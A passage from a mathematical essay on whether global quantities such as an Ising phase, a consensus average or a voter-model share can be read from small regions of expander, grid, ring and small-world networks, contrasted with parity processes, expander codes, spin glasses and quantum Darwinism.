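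On the complete graph, the two halves can't each maintain their own consensus, because every node has almost exactly the same majority among its neighbors. On a sparse graph, each node has only d neighbors, so the halves can hold separate consensuses even when many edges and short paths connect them. While the process is trapped in such a state, a small region typically shows which half it is in but little about which value is ahead overall.

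Friendly bisections affect how a consensus forms, but not whether the sign is an equilibrium latent. The one positive result for balanced starts is a theorem, cited by Li and Sly, that for β < 1/(8√(d−1)), Glauber dynamics from uniformly random spins reaches the full equilibrium distribution in subexponential time. Subexponential time can still be far longer than log n.

### The same separation on the square grid

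A phase can also form quickly and last on graphs that are not expanders. Gheissari and Sly (2026), in *Rapid phase ordering of Ising dynamics on $\mathbb{Z}^2$*, study a square grid with wrapped edges, at every β above the grid's threshold. Each spin starts at +1 independently with probability p. If p is above some fixed p₀ < 1, the process soon settles into the plus phase. They don't give a value for p₀, but expect any p above ½ to work.

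The table compares the theorems for a network of n nodes, with time in units of n updates.

| Theorem | Network and coupling | Starts it covers | Time to settle | Time it then stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gheissari, Sly and Sohn | Random regular, d ≥ 7, β above order (log d)/d | Any, with magnetization above order 1/log d | Order log n | Exponential in n |
| Li and Sly | Random regular, β = C/d with C large | Any, with a majority that can shrink as C and d grow | Order log n | Exponential in n |
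| Paliy and Sohn | Random regular, large d, c₀/d ≤ β ≤ 1/(16√d) | Any, with magnetization of at least 2β | Order log n | Exponential in n |
| Gheissari and Sly | Square grid, any β above the threshold | Independent spins, +1 with probability above p₀ | Less than any fixed power of n | Exponential in √n |

For random starts with a strong bias, the expander is only modestly faster. Its phase lasts much longer, though, because far more edges have to disagree as the system moves from one majority to the other.

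The more important difference is which starting configurations the theorems cover. On the grid, the −1 spins must be scattered at random, so that they form small islands that the surrounding +1 spins can dissolve. If the −1 spins are grouped together, they can last much longer. For example, if a strip of 100 columns in a 1,000 × 1,000 grid is −1 and everything else is +1, the magnetization is 0.8, but every node at the edge of the strip still has the same spin as three of its four neighbours. Gheissari and Sinclair note that at very low temperatures, such strips slow settling by a power of n. They expect settling to take exponentially long for the corresponding slabs in three or more dimensions.

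While the strip lasts, about 10% of small regions indicate the wrong majority, however many spins they contain. An observer who doesn't know where the strip is and relies on the majority in one region has about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the overall majority. On the random regular graphs that the theorems cover, if a magnetization of 0.8 meets the theorem's condition and the graph is large enough, no arrangement of 100,000 −1 spins among a million nodes can persist like the strip. This supports the original argument's claim that a large region of an expander cannot stay opposed to the rest, but only once the network has a clear majority.

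## Theorems on averaging and copying between neighbours

In two processes simpler than the Ising model, the random walk on the graph directly governs the state. In the first, each node repeatedly averages its value with its neighbours' values. In the second, called the voter model, each node copies a random neighbour. Fast mixing on the graph spreads the global state in both processes, whereas in the Ising model it implies nothing about the spins unless the coupling is known.

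### Repeated averaging

In the DeGroot model of social learning, people start with numerical opinions and keep replacing them with averages of the opinions around them. In the lazy version, each node gives half the weight to its own value and divides the other half equally among its neighbours. If x(t) lists all the values after t steps, then

x(t+1) = P x(t), with P = ½I + ½A

where I leaves every value unchanged and A replaces it with the neighbours' mean. P is also the matrix of a random walk that stays put half the time.

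On a graph where every node has d neighbours, P preserves the overall average. Any starting pattern is a sum of eigenvectors of P, and each step multiplies the kth eigenvector by its eigenvalue λₖ. The average has eigenvalue 1 and all the others are smaller, so after t steps the slowest-decaying deviation has shrunk to λ₂ᵗ of its original size. *How Homophily Affects Diffusion and Learning in Networks* (2008) uses λ₂ in this way to measure how quickly a society converges.

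On a ring of 1,000 nodes, the pattern that fades most slowly is a single wave, high on one side and low on the other. Its eigenvalue is cos²(π/1,000), or about 0.99999, so it takes about 101,000 steps to shrink by a factor of e. *On the convergence of densities of finite voter models* (Chen, Choi and Cox, 2013) applies a theorem of Joel Friedman, which shows that the second eigenvalue of A for random d-regular graphs is at most about 2√(d−1)/d. With d = 3 this gives λ₂ ≈ 0.971, and the slowest deviation shrinks by a factor of e in about 34 steps. The random 3-regular graph still needs about 34 steps with a million nodes, when the ring needs about 100 billion.

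Convergence alone doesn't show when one node reveals the average, because the average of many independent values hardly varies. Suppose the starting values are independent normal variables with variance 1. The average then has variance 1/n, and a typical node's deviation from it has variance S/n, where S is the sum of λₖ²ᵗ over all the eigenvalues except the first. The node's value therefore gives

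½ log₂(1 + 1/S) bits

about the average. With 1,000 nodes, this reaches half a bit within 120 steps on the expander and after about 40,000 steps on the ring. After 240 steps, a node of the expander gives at least 5 bits.

### Averaging with fresh noise

Without noise, any connected graph eventually reaches exact consensus, and the only advantage of an expander is speed. Fresh noise at every step makes the graph matter permanently. Let each node's value receive an independent disturbance with variance σ² per step. The size of the kth deviation then settles where shrinkage balances noise, at v = λₖ²v + σ². A typical node's squared distance from the current average is therefore

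(σ²/n) Σ 1/(1 − λₖ²)

summed over all eigenvalues except the first. Jadbabaie and Olshevsky (2015), in *Scaling laws for consensus protocols subject to noise*, derive this as a special case of a formula based on how long random walks take to reach each node. The average itself has no equilibrium. It wanders, gaining variance σ²/n per step.

To express the result as a redundancy error, let Λ be the current average, rounded to the nearest multiple of δ. Suppose all values of Λ are equally likely beforehand and a node typically deviates from the average by s, where s is at least about as large as δ. Observing the node then leaves about log₂(4.13 s/δ) bits of uncertainty about Λ. The table applies this formula to networks of a million nodes with δ = σ. The grids have wrapped edges.

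| Network | Neighbours per node | Steps for slowest deviation to shrink by e | Typical distance from current average | Uncertainty about the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 100 billion | 408σ | 10.7 bits |
| Square grid | 4 | 200,000 | 2.2σ | 3.2 bits |
| Random regular | 4 | 14 | 1.4σ | 2.5 bits |
| Cubic grid | 6 | 3,000 | 1.4σ | 2.5 bits |
| Random regular | 6 | 7 | 1.3σ | 2.4 bits |

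If the average could be anywhere in a range of a million σ, it has about 20 bits of entropy. One node of the random 4-regular graph provides all but 2.5 of those bits, while one node of the ring provides about half of them.

The cubic grid does almost as well as an expander, although its slowest deviation takes hundreds of times longer to fade. *Coherence in Large-Scale Networks* (Bamieh, Jovanović and colleagues, 2011) explains that this is because the variance depends on all the eigenvalues, and the slow patterns on a grid with three or more dimensions are too few to matter. It proves that the variance grows in proportion to n on a ring and to log n on a square grid, and stays bounded in three dimensions and above. So expansion is sufficient but not necessary for a bounded error, and the second eigenvalue is a poor predictor of redundancy under noise.

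Bamieh and colleagues show that the same growth rates apply to every linear rule that treats all nodes alike, uses only differences between nearby nodes and limits the size of the corrections, so a cleverer local rule of this kind would not avoid the growth on the ring. They also simulate a line of 100 vehicles that follow a related rule. Gaps between neighbouring vehicles stay steady while the whole line slowly stretches and contracts, so the spacing around one vehicle reveals little about the line as a whole.

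Short paths between nodes do not guarantee that disagreement stays bounded either. Jadbabaie and Olshevsky compare a star, in which one centre is joined to every other node, with two stars joined by an edge between their centres. No two nodes of the double star are more than three hops apart, yet its disagreement grows in proportion to n, while that of the single star stays bounded. Each centre of the double star splits its weight among about n/2 neighbours, so the other centre gets a weight of order 1/n, and the values in the two halves drift apart.

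### Regions under noisy averaging

Whether a larger region improves the estimate depends on how similar its nodes' errors are. This similarity can be calculated from electrical resistance in the continuous-time version, where each node drifts towards each neighbour at rate 1. *Single-Chord Augmentation of Weighted Cycles for Algebraic Connectivity and Network Coherence* (2026) states that the mean squared difference between two nodes' values is σ²R/2, where R is the resistance between them when every edge is replaced with a one-ohm resistor.

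On a ring of 1,000 nodes, R is about 1 for neighbours and 250 for opposite nodes. On a large random 3-regular graph, R is typically 2/3 for neighbours and 4/3 for distant nodes, so distance makes little difference. The values for the random graph come from the tree, where an endless branch has resistance 2 because it consists of one edge followed by two more such branches in parallel.

The same circuit gives the best estimate of the average from a connected, cycle-free region of s nodes. The region has s + 2 outgoing edges, each leading into a branch of resistance 2, and the error of the estimate has variance

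σ²/(s + 2)

A ball of ten nodes therefore has half the typical error of a single node. For larger regions the error falls as 1/√s, as it did for the exact magnetization on the complete graph. A stretch of a ring has two outgoing edges regardless of its length, and on a ring of 1,000 nodes, the typical error of ten adjacent nodes is only about 1% lower than that of a single node.

Expansion also helps with mediation. Given the current average, two nodes r hops apart on the random 3-regular graph have a correlation of about 2⁻ʳ, or about one millionth at 20 hops. On a ring, opposite nodes have a correlation of −0.5 given the average, because when one side is above the average, the other tends to be below it. These nodes share 0.21 bits that the average doesn't explain. The current average is therefore close to a natural latent for small, scattered regions of the expander, up to the precision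 the regions allow. Adjacent halves of the expander still share detail across the many edges that connect them.

### Copying a random neighbour

In the voter model, every node holds one of two opinions. Each node copies the opinion of a randomly chosen neighbour at random times, on average once per unit of time. Let u be the share of nodes that hold opinion 1. On a regular graph, each edge between two nodes that disagree is equally likely to change u in either direction, so u fluctuates with no tendency to rise or fall until it reaches 0 or 1.

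Unlike the Ising model at strong coupling, this model has no separated phases. A million-node network can spend a long time with 40%, 50% or 60% of its nodes holding opinion 1, so the natural candidate for a latent is the current share, which is a continuous quantity.

A node copied its opinion from a neighbour, which had earlier copied one of its own neighbours, and so on. The path backwards in time is a random walk. If two such walks meet, they merge, because both opinions came from the same source. Two nodes can therefore disagree only if their walks have not met.

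Chen and colleagues use these walks to determine when u behaves as it would if everyone could copy everyone. Let t_meet be the average time for two independent walks from random starting points to meet. They prove that, if the nodes start with independent opinions and time is measured in units of t_meet, u follows the Wright–Fisher diffusion in the limit of large networks:

du = √(u(1 − u)) dW

where W is standard Brownian motion. Population geneticists use this equation for the random drift of a gene's frequency. One sufficient condition is that no small group of nodes attracts a fixed share of the walk's visits and that the walk's mixing time is negligible compared with t_meet. For reversible walks, such as those on ordinary undirected graphs, a condition based on the second eigenvalue can replace the one on mixing time.

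Regular expanders satisfy these conditions easily, because their walks mix in order log n time and take order n to meet. The square grid satisfies them narrowly, with a mixing time of order n and a meeting time of order n log n. On a ring both times are of order n², so the condition fails. The ring can satisfy it if each node may copy any node within m places, provided m grows faster than √n. For a million nodes, that means well over 1,000 places in each direction.

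### Why neighbourhoods follow the global share

Trace back the opinions of two neighbours on a random d-regular graph. Their walks may soon meet, which on the corresponding tree happens with probability 1/(d−1). Otherwise they separate and, after a time of order log n, are at nearly random places in the network. The share u has barely changed in the meantime. With d = 3 and a million nodes, it typically moves by 0.002 in 14 units of time. The two neighbours then disagree with probability close to

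2u(1 − u) · (d−2)/(d−1)

Avena, Baldasso and colleagues (2022), in *Discordant edges for the voter model on regular random graphs*, prove this for the share of edges whose endpoints disagree. Starting from independent opinions, that share falls to the value in the formula in a time that does not depend on n, stays there until times of order n, and then changes with u. With d = 3, if the endpoints of 16% of edges disagree, the minority opinion is held by 20% of the nodes, but the share does not determine which opinion that is.

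A randomly chosen node is equally informative about u on every regular graph, whether a ring or an expander, because it holds opinion 1 with probability u. The informativeness of a region varies between graphs because nearby nodes often have the same source. Given u, two nodes r hops apart on a random 4-regular graph have a correlation of 3⁻ʳ, which is about 0.00002 at ten hops. On a million-node square grid, nodes ten steps apart in a straight line have a correlation of about 0.46.

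If the true share is near one half, a connected region of 196 nodes on the 4-regular expander estimates it with a standard error of about 0.05, provided the estimate weights each node by its number of outgoing edges. This leaves about 1.3 bits of uncertainty about the share rounded to the nearest tenth. A 14 × 14 block of the grid has a standard error of about 0.35, only slightly better than the 0.5 from a single node. Both networks have four neighbours per node and satisfy the Wright–Fisher theorem, but a modest region is a fair sample of the whole only on the expander.

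At an even split, about 33% of edges on the expander connect nodes that disagree, compared with about 11% on the grid. Contrary to the usual picture of consensus, the grid's greater local agreement makes a region less informative about the whole.

### How long consensus takes

When two opinions start with equal shares, the Wright–Fisher equation gives an average consensus time of 2 ln 2 (about 1.39) times t_meet. Avena and colleagues report that t_meet is close to n(d−1)/(2(d−2)) on random regular graphs. Such a graph with a million nodes therefore takes about 1.4 million units of time to reach consensus if d = 3 and about 1.0 million if d = 4. A square grid of the same size takes about 3 million. On a ring, t_meet is about n²/12, or 83 billion units for a million nodes.

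*On the coalescence time of reversible random walks* (2010) shows that, on any graph and from any starting opinions, the expected consensus time is at most a constant times the longest expected time for a walk to get from one node to another.

The voter model on an expander quickly makes each neighbourhood representative of the whole graph, but takes far longer to reach consensus. In a simulation by Avena and colleagues with 1,000 nodes and d = 3, local disagreement settled within about 5 units of time and consensus took about 2,600.

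Changing the graph while opinions spread speeds up consensus a little. In *The voter model on random regular graphs with random rewiring*, Avena, Baldasso and colleagues (2025) prove that u still follows the Wright–Fisher diffusion when edges are continually rewired at random. By their formula, replacing each edge about once per unit of time reduces the average consensus time for d = 3 from 1.4n to 0.9n. Even extremely fast rewiring could only halve the original 1.4n, to the value for the complete graph.

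### Current state, final consensus and initial opinions

With noiseless averaging on a regular graph, the current average, the final consensus and the initial average are the same number. In the voter model they can differ. The share u of nodes holding opinion 1 stays constant in expectation, so the probability that opinion 1 wins is exactly u. An observer who sees every node still has 0.97 bits of uncertainty about the final consensus when u = 0.6, and 0.47 bits when u = 0.9. No region gives more information than the whole network, so even a region that gives an accurate estimate of the current share may give almost no information about the outcome.

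The final consensus is equally uninformative about the past. All the walks merge into one when traced back to the start, so every node ends up with the initial opinion of a single node. *Voter Model stability with respect to conservative noises* (2025) notes that each node has the same chance, 1/n, of being that source. If fair coin flips set the initial opinions of 1,000 nodes, the final consensus matches the initial majority only 51.3% of the time and carries about 0.0007 bits of information about the initial configuration.

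Averaging preserves more information. With the same 1,000 coin flips coded as +1 and −1, repeated averaging brings every node to their exact mean, which reveals the initial majority unless there was a tie. The mean has only about 6 bits of entropy, so most of the 1,000 bits in the individual opinions cannot be recovered from it.

Faster convergence does not make the consensus a better summary of the initial opinions. *Degree-Weighted Social Learning* (2023) cites a result of Golub and Jackson that the accuracy of the final belief is independent of how quickly people converge on it. On a star, lazy averaging halves the slowest-decaying deviation at every step, but the centre's initial opinion has half the weight in the consensus, however many people there are. Averaging on a ring converges very slowly but gives everyone's initial opinion equal weight.

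Under constant noise, the network's average drifts randomly, so the initial average is gradually lost. The 1,000-node expander settles within 250 steps, and its average moves by only about 0.5σ in that time. On the ring, the slowest deviation takes 100,000 steps to shrink by a factor of e, and the average moves by about 10σ over those steps. In *Network-based consensus averaging with general noisy channels*, Rajagopal and Wainwright (2008) keep the average from drifting forever by damping the updates. They prove that the nodes then reach exact consensus despite the noise, and that for one type of noise the gap between the first two eigenvalues controls the size of the error.

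Exact consensus makes redundancy trivial. Once every node holds the same value, any node reveals it, and given that value the nodes share no other information. This is as true on a ring as on an expander, so it can't support a claim about expansion. The shared value has one bit of entropy if two evenly matched opinions compete, and about ten bits if each of 1,000 nodes starts with its own opinion, because the consensus then identifies the node whose opinion won. *Coalescing random walks and voting on connected graphs* (2012) shows that the expected time to reach consensus equals the expected time for random walks from every node to merge into one, which is about 2n on a random 3-regular graph with n nodes.

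## Counterexamples in which mixing hides the global state

Averaging and copying make every node informative about the whole network. Other interactions, such as taking parities, can spread information just as widely, but that information can't be recovered from any small region.

In Wentworth and Lorell's gas example, the kinetic energies of any 10,000 molecules typically give the average over the whole gas to within about 0.8%. By contrast, an observer who sees 999,999 of a million fair coin flips still has a full bit of uncertainty about their parity (whether the number of heads is odd or even), because the last coin is equally likely to be heads or tails. Parity therefore fails even weak redundancy. It also fails mediation, because the coins start out independent, but given the parity, any 999,999 of them determine the last one.

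A simple process on an expander can preserve a parity of the whole graph that can't be determined from any smaller set of nodes. Each node holds a 0 or a 1, initially at random. Each step picks a random edge, tosses a coin and, if it lands heads, flips the values at both ends. The number of 1s changes by two or not at all, so its parity never changes. The parity of any smaller set of nodes becomes completely random as soon as the process picks an edge that leads out of the set. On a random 3-regular graph with a million nodes, 10 million steps erase practically everything about the initial values except their overall parity.

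This process mixes rapidly within each of two classes of configurations, just as a ferromagnet can mix rapidly within a phase. The overall parity is a natural latent between the first configuration and the last, because each determines it and the two share almost no other information. But at any single moment, if any one node is left out, the rest look like independent coin flips.

The global state becomes readable from a few nodes if each step instead swaps the values at the two ends of an edge. The process then preserves the number of 1s, not just its parity. Suppose either 30% or 70% of the nodes started with a 1. Once the swaps have shuffled the values, a majority vote among any 21 nodes identifies the correct case 97% of the time.

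### A code on seven nodes

Error-correcting codes can satisfy weak redundancy and mediation perfectly but still fail strong redundancy. The [7,4] Hamming code encodes a four-bit message as a seven-bit codeword by adding three parity bits, each computed from three message bits. Any two of the 16 codewords differ in at least three positions, so if any two bits are missing, the other five still determine the codeword.

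Seven nodes each hold one bit of the codeword for a uniformly random message. Every parity rule that all the codewords obey involves exactly four bits, so any three bits are independent and uniformly random.

Let Λ be the codeword. Λ determines every position, so mediation is exact. Any six positions determine Λ, so weak redundancy is exact too. But a single position supplies only one of Λ's four bits, so H(Λ|Xᵢ) = 3. A different choice of latent would not help, because any two positions are independent, so the only variable that every position determines is a constant.

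As with the die rolls, grouping the observables can produce strong redundancy. There are 35 ways to split the seven positions into a group of three and a group of four. In 28 of them, the group of four determines the values of the other three positions. Those three values are then an exact natural latent between the two groups, with three bits of entropy.

Grouping also helps with the normal variable and its 24 noisy measurements in *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*. The variable's weak redundancy error is only 0.03 bits, and grouping the measurements into two blocks of 12 reduces the strong redundancy error from 2.1 to 0.49 bits.

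Each of those measurements is informative by itself, so a modest number of them gives a fair estimate. In a code, a group of positions can be useless until it is very large. The Hamming code with 1,048,575 positions can restore any two missing positions from the rest, but any 524,287 positions, almost half, look like independent coin flips.

One could instead require that any 2% of the nodes reveal Λ. This is closer to how people recognise ordinary objects. A single atom of a dog could just as well belong to a cat, but a dog that has lost many atoms is still recognisable. But an encoded variable can also meet this requirement. With Adi Shamir's 1979 secret-sharing method, a million nodes can each hold a 20-bit number such that any 20,000 of them determine the secret and any 19,999 give no information about it.

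### Codes built from expanders

In the long Hamming code, each parity rule involves about half of the network. Codes can also hide information with rules that each involve only a few nodes, and expanders are especially good for this. Sipser and Spielman introduced such codes in *Expander codes* (1996). The graph has N nodes that hold bits on one side and fewer checks on the other, and each bit is connected to D checks. A codeword is any assignment of bits that gives every check an even number of neighbouring 1s.

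The graph must expand in the sense that every set S of up to αN bits has at least (1−ε)D|S| different checks as neighbours, for constants α > 0 and ε < ½. The proof in the University of Washington's *expander codes* notes shows how this keeps codewords far apart. Let S be the set of positions where two codewords differ, and suppose it contains at most αN bits. Let u be the number of checks with exactly one neighbour in S. Every other check next to S uses at least two of the D|S| edges that leave S, so

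D|S| ≥ u + 2((1−ε)D|S| − u)

and therefore u ≥ (1−2ε)D|S|, which is above zero. But a check with exactly one neighbour in S would have an even number of 1s in one codeword and an odd number in the other, which is impossible. Any two codewords must therefore differ in more than αN positions.

*Improved Decoding of Expander Codes* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) raises this minimum difference to about αN/(2ε) and shows that expansion alone cannot guarantee more. With ε = 0.1, this is 5αN, so the message is fully recoverable if fewer than 5αN bits are missing. The paper's linear-time algorithm also corrects about 1.9αN wrong bits at this ε, compared with 0.8αN for Sipser and Spielman's.

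Expansion thus preserves the message very well, but does not make it readable from a region. If a code has half as many checks as bits, a million-bit codeword encodes at least 500,000 bits of message, and a region of 22 nodes can supply at most 22 of them.

Two small, distant regions also typically share no information about the message. They share information only if some combination of checks produces a parity rule that involves bits in both regions and no bits elsewhere. To link distant regions, the combination must include a chain of checks between them. In a random graph, sets of checks expand too, and many bits along the chain therefore appear in only one of its checks. Those bits remain in the rule, so it extends beyond the two regions.

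Some expander codes do let an observer recover part of the codeword from relatively few nodes. In *Local Correctability of Expander Codes*, Hemenway, Ostrovsky and Wootters (2013) place one symbol on each edge of a graph so that the symbols around each node form a codeword of a small inner code. A few symbols around a node then determine any other symbol there. Their algorithm works outwards from the symbol being recovered, through several layers of neighbours, until it reaches positions scattered almost uniformly over the graph. It reads about N^δ symbols, where δ can be any positive constant, and tolerates errors in a constant fraction of them.

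Rapid graph mixing helps here because it scatters the positions. However, the positions depend on which symbol the observer wants, and they do not form a connected region.

In the Hadamard code, the redund depends on how positions are grouped into parts. The code has one position for every subset of k message bits, and each position holds the parity of its subset. Suppose each part is a pair of positions whose subsets differ only in whether they contain the first message bit. The two parities in a pair differ exactly when that bit is 1, so the bit can be computed from any pair. With k = 20, the first message bit is a perfect redund over 524,288 pairs. If the positions are instead paired by whether their subsets contain the second message bit, that bit becomes the redund.

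This code needs over a million positions to encode a 20-bit message. Hemenway and colleagues note that in the best codes known in 2013 that recover a message bit from a constant or logarithmic number of positions, the ratio of message length to codeword length also approaches zero as messages get longer.

### Spin glasses and many phases

Random interactions can also make distant nodes informative without producing a majority. A spin glass is an Ising model in which each edge has an equal chance of favouring agreement or disagreement. Gerschenfeld and Montanari study this model on random graphs with an average of 2γ neighbours per node. They prove that distant spins carry information about a given node if

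2γ tanh² β > 1

and carry none if the left-hand side is below 1. In a ferromagnet, where every edge favours agreement, the corresponding condition does not square tanh β. With four neighbours per node on average and tanh β = 0.6, the left-hand side is 1.44, so distant spins are informative.

The magnetization does not capture this information. Reversing one spin along with the preferences of all its edges leaves the probabilities unchanged, and the new preferences are just as likely as the old ones. The correlation between any two spins is therefore as likely to be positive as negative. Averaged over all possible edge preferences, the variance of the magnetization is exactly 1/n, the same as for independent fair coin flips.

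The proof instead uses the overlap between two independent configurations of the same model, meaning the share of nodes where they agree minus the share where they differ. When 2γ tanh² β is below 1, the overlap tends to zero and the graph behaves like the corresponding random tree, on which distant spins are uninformative. When 2γ tanh² β is above 1, distant spins are informative on the tree, and also on the graph if the overlap still tends to zero. If the overlap does not tend to zero, many distant pairs of spins on the graph must be correlated, so distant spins are informative in that case too.

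A system can have a redund even without a magnetization. Suppose each node of an ordinary ferromagnet has a random + or − label, and we reverse the spin of every node labelled − and the preference of every edge between nodes with different labels. The magnetization disappears, but an observer who knows the labels can still read the phase from a small ball, while one who knows neither the labels nor the edge preferences learns nothing about it from the same ball.

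In a true spin glass, no set of labels makes every edge favour agreement. Some cycles have an odd number of edges that favour disagreement, so no configuration satisfies every edge in those cycles.

Conflicting constraints can also divide the likely configurations into many phases, or clusters. Gerschenfeld and Montanari cite evidence from statistical physics that this happens in problems like colouring a random graph so that neighbours differ. They also argue informally that this division makes distant nodes informative, because all but a few of the nodes together determine the cluster, which affects the likely values of the rest.

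The cluster is then weakly redundant but usually far too detailed to be a redund over small regions. If there are n = 1,000,000 nodes and 2^(0.01n) equally likely clusters, identifying the cluster takes 10,000 bits, but a region of 22 two-valued nodes can hold at most 22 bits. An error-correcting code is an extreme case in which every cluster is a single configuration. The phase of a ferromagnet is only one bit, so even a small region can hold it.

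A few scattered nodes may not have even one bit of information about the cluster in common. Gerschenfeld and Montanari consider colourings with q colours that penalise neighbours for having the same colour but don't forbid it. For almost all average numbers of neighbours below 2(q−1) ln(q−1), or nearly 40 for ten colours, they show that the colours of any few nodes chosen in advance are almost independent and uniformly random. In the same range, distant nodes are informative exactly when they are informative on the corresponding tree. If they are, an observer must see a large part of the network to use that information.

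### Random quantum states

Physicists study a similar contrast under the name quantum Darwinism. Zurek (2022) argues in *Quantum Theory of the Classical* that observers can agree about an object because its surroundings contain many copies of certain information about it. For example, thousands of cameras could each record how a coin landed from a small fraction of the light it scatters.

In *Quantum Darwinism*, Blume-Kohout and Zurek examine whether typical quantum states contain such copies. They divide an object's surroundings into many parts and calculate how much information a random selection of parts contains about the object. In their first model, the state of the object and its surroundings is drawn uniformly at random from all possible states. In their second, which they call a branching state, each part interacts separately with the object and records the same property of it.

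The table shows the average information about an object made of one quantum bit, or qubit, with 16 more qubits in its surroundings. Because of entanglement, the quantum mutual information can reach two bits, even though the object has at most one bit of entropy.

| Qubits observed, out of 16 | Random state | Branching state |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0002 bits | 0.80 bits |
| 4 | 0.004 bits | 0.95 bits |
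| 6 | 0.07 bits | 0.99 bits |
| 8 | 1.0 bits | 1.0 bits |
| 12 | 2.0 bits | 1.05 bits |

In a random state, small selections of the surroundings contain almost no information about an object, and the information appears only when the observer has about half of the surroundings. Blume-Kohout and Zurek call this anti-redundancy and compare it to parities and error-correcting codes. They show that exceptions become exponentially rare as the number of parts grows. They conclude that the Universe does not evolve into random states, because real surroundings contain many copies of information about objects.

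They also require a division into parts that the observer cannot change. If the observer could redraw the parts freely, any state in which the object is entangled with its surroundings would count as redundant. The pairs in the Hadamard code raise the same problem.

Physicists say that a system scrambles information when it spreads information that was initially local over many parts jointly. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *Relevance between Information scrambling and quantum Darwinism*, measure this with

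I₃ = I(S;B) + I(S;C) − I(S;BC)

where S is the object and B and C are two parts of its surroundings. The same formula applies to classical variables. If B and C are both copies of a random bit S, I₃ is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If B and C are coin flips and S is their parity, I₃ is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. For the phase of the 3-regular ferromagnet at tanh β = 0.6 and two distant balls of radius 2, it is about 0.97.

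Tian and colleagues find that I₃ is positive when the surroundings hold redundant copies and negative when scrambling has destroyed the redundancy. Their evidence comes from particular families of states and from simulations with only a few qubits. In one simulation, redundancy was clearest when I₃ peaked. When I₃ was only 0.003, the information grew in proportion to the number of qubits observed, without any redundancy, so a positive I₃ is not enough to establish a redund.

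### Copying and encoding on the same graph

*Solvable model of quantum Darwinism-encoding transitions* (Ferté and Cao, 2023) keeps the graph the same and varies only the interactions. One qubit enters at the root of a tree whose number of branches doubles at every step. At each branching, a gate copies one property of the incoming qubit to a new qubit. On each branch, with probability p, a random operation changes which property the next gate copies.

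If p is below 3/5, a random selection of any fixed share of the final qubits, however small, reveals one classical bit about the original qubit when the tree is large. If p is above 3/4, a random selection of less than half of the final qubits reveals nothing about it. Between these values, some circuits copy and others encode, and at p = 0.7, about 44% copy. The tree is the same in every case, so its shape does not determine whether small selections are informative.

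They also consider eavesdroppers who copy qubits at random from an encoding circuit. If the eavesdroppers copy more than about 13% of the qubits, all of their records together reveal one bit about the original. But if any fixed share of the records is missing, there is always some chance that the rest reveal nothing.

Classical networks can encode information in a similar way, but how many nodes an observer must read to recover it depends on what the observer already knows. Suppose each step picks a random edge and replaces the bit at one end with the parity of both ends. After enough steps, each final bit is the parity of a random selection of about half of the initial bits. An observer who knows which edges the process picked wants to recover one of the initial bits. If all the other bits started at 0 and the observer knows this, about half of the nodes now hold copies of the unknown bit,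 and ten random nodes include at least one copy 99.9% of the time. If the other bits started as coin flips unknown to the observer, the observer must read almost the entire network.

In Ferté and Cao's model, small selections of qubits can be uninformative even though every new qubit starts in a known state. A quantum system therefore needs fewer random inputs than a classical one to hide information from small regions. The halfway point in the table is also specific to quantum states. Recovering a classical parity requires every bit, and Shamir's method can require any chosen number of shares.

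The analogy with Glauber dynamics is weaker still. A quantum circuit is reversible, so information that disappears from small regions remains in the whole system, whereas Glauber dynamics replaces old values with new random ones and can erase information. Also, even when a ferromagnet is at equilibrium, its phase can be identifiable from every large enough region, so Blume-Kohout and Zurek's result about random quantum states does not imply that redundancy is rare in classical equilibrium.

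The third step of the argument for easier redundancy therefore works only if the interactions copy or align a few quantities, so that each region on its own supplies nearly all of the H(Λ) bits, in addition to spreading a change in one place to every other place. Ferromagnetic coupling, averaging and copying can do this, but interactions that only fix the parity of many nodes do not. The number of quantities must be small because a region of s nodes, each with q possible values, can hold at most s log₂ q bits.

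Expansion may still matter for interactions that do copy information. Ferté and Cao suggest that a quantum system might need an expanding geometry to keep copying information into small fragments, because information spreads more slowly in ordinary finite-dimensional spaces, but they leave the question open.

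## Simulations on small-world and random networks

Small-world networks let a simulation gradually shorten the distances between nodes while keeping the interaction fixed. The standard method, which Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz introduced in 1998, starts from a ring or a grid and reattaches one end of each link to a random node with probability p, which creates shortcuts. Raising p from 0 to 1 changes the network from a spatial one to one close to a random graph.

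With a small p, such a network is almost an expander. Some stretches of a large ring have no shortcuts, and these have the same few outgoing edges regardless of length. If shortcuts attach to 2% of the nodes in a ring of a million, the longest such stretch typically has about 500 nodes. For much longer stretches, the number of outgoing edges is roughly proportional to length.

### How shortcuts create a phase

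The Ising model on a large ring has no ordered phase at any positive temperature, but adding shortcuts creates one. Barrat and Weigt, in *On the properties of small-world network models*, simulated the model on rings of 500 to 8,000 nodes, with each node initially linked to its k nearest neighbours on either side (k = 2 or 3). For every positive p they tried, they found a transition to an ordered phase at a positive temperature (1/β in the notation used here). At small p, this temperature is proportional to 2k/ln(1/p), so it falls only slowly as shortcuts become rarer.

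They also solve a simplified version analytically, in which each node has k parallel links to the next node on either side. For small p, the phase appears above

β ≈ ln(1/(2kp)) / (2k)

With k = 2, the threshold β is about 0.8 if 1% of the links are shortcuts and about 1.4 if 0.1% are. Without shortcuts, this ring would break into stretches of roughly 250 matching spins at β = 1.4. With p = 0.001, a stretch of that length contains about one endpoint of a shortcut. If shortcuts are much rarer, most stretches connect to the rest of the ring only at their ends, and each settles on its own value. *Spatial Networks* (2010) gives a similar argument for rings in general.

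The remaining ring links matter too, because they join the ends of different shortcuts. When Barrat and Weigt delete all the ring links, a phase is possible only if p is above 0.29 for k = 2, or 0.18 for k = 3.

*Spatial Networks* reports simulations by Chatterjee and Sen in which the probability of a shortcut of length ℓ falls as ℓ^(−α). They found a phase at positive temperature for α between 0 and 2, including even rings on which long shortcuts are much rarer than short ones.

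A square grid already has an ordered phase, and shortcuts extend it to weaker couplings. In *Ising model in small-world networks*, Herrero simulated square grids of up to 200 × 200 nodes and cubic lattices of up to 40 × 40 × 40, keeping the average number of neighbours at four and six respectively. On the square grid, shortcuts raise the transition temperature by an amount roughly proportional to √p when p is below 0.01, so four times as many shortcuts produce about twice the rise. Again, the transition occurs when the typical size of a correlated patch reaches the typical distance between shortcut ends. The same reasoning predicts a rise proportional to p^0.53 on the cubic lattice, but the simulations gave p^0.96. Herrero attributes the mismatch to values of p that were still too large, with shortcut ends only about five nodes apart.

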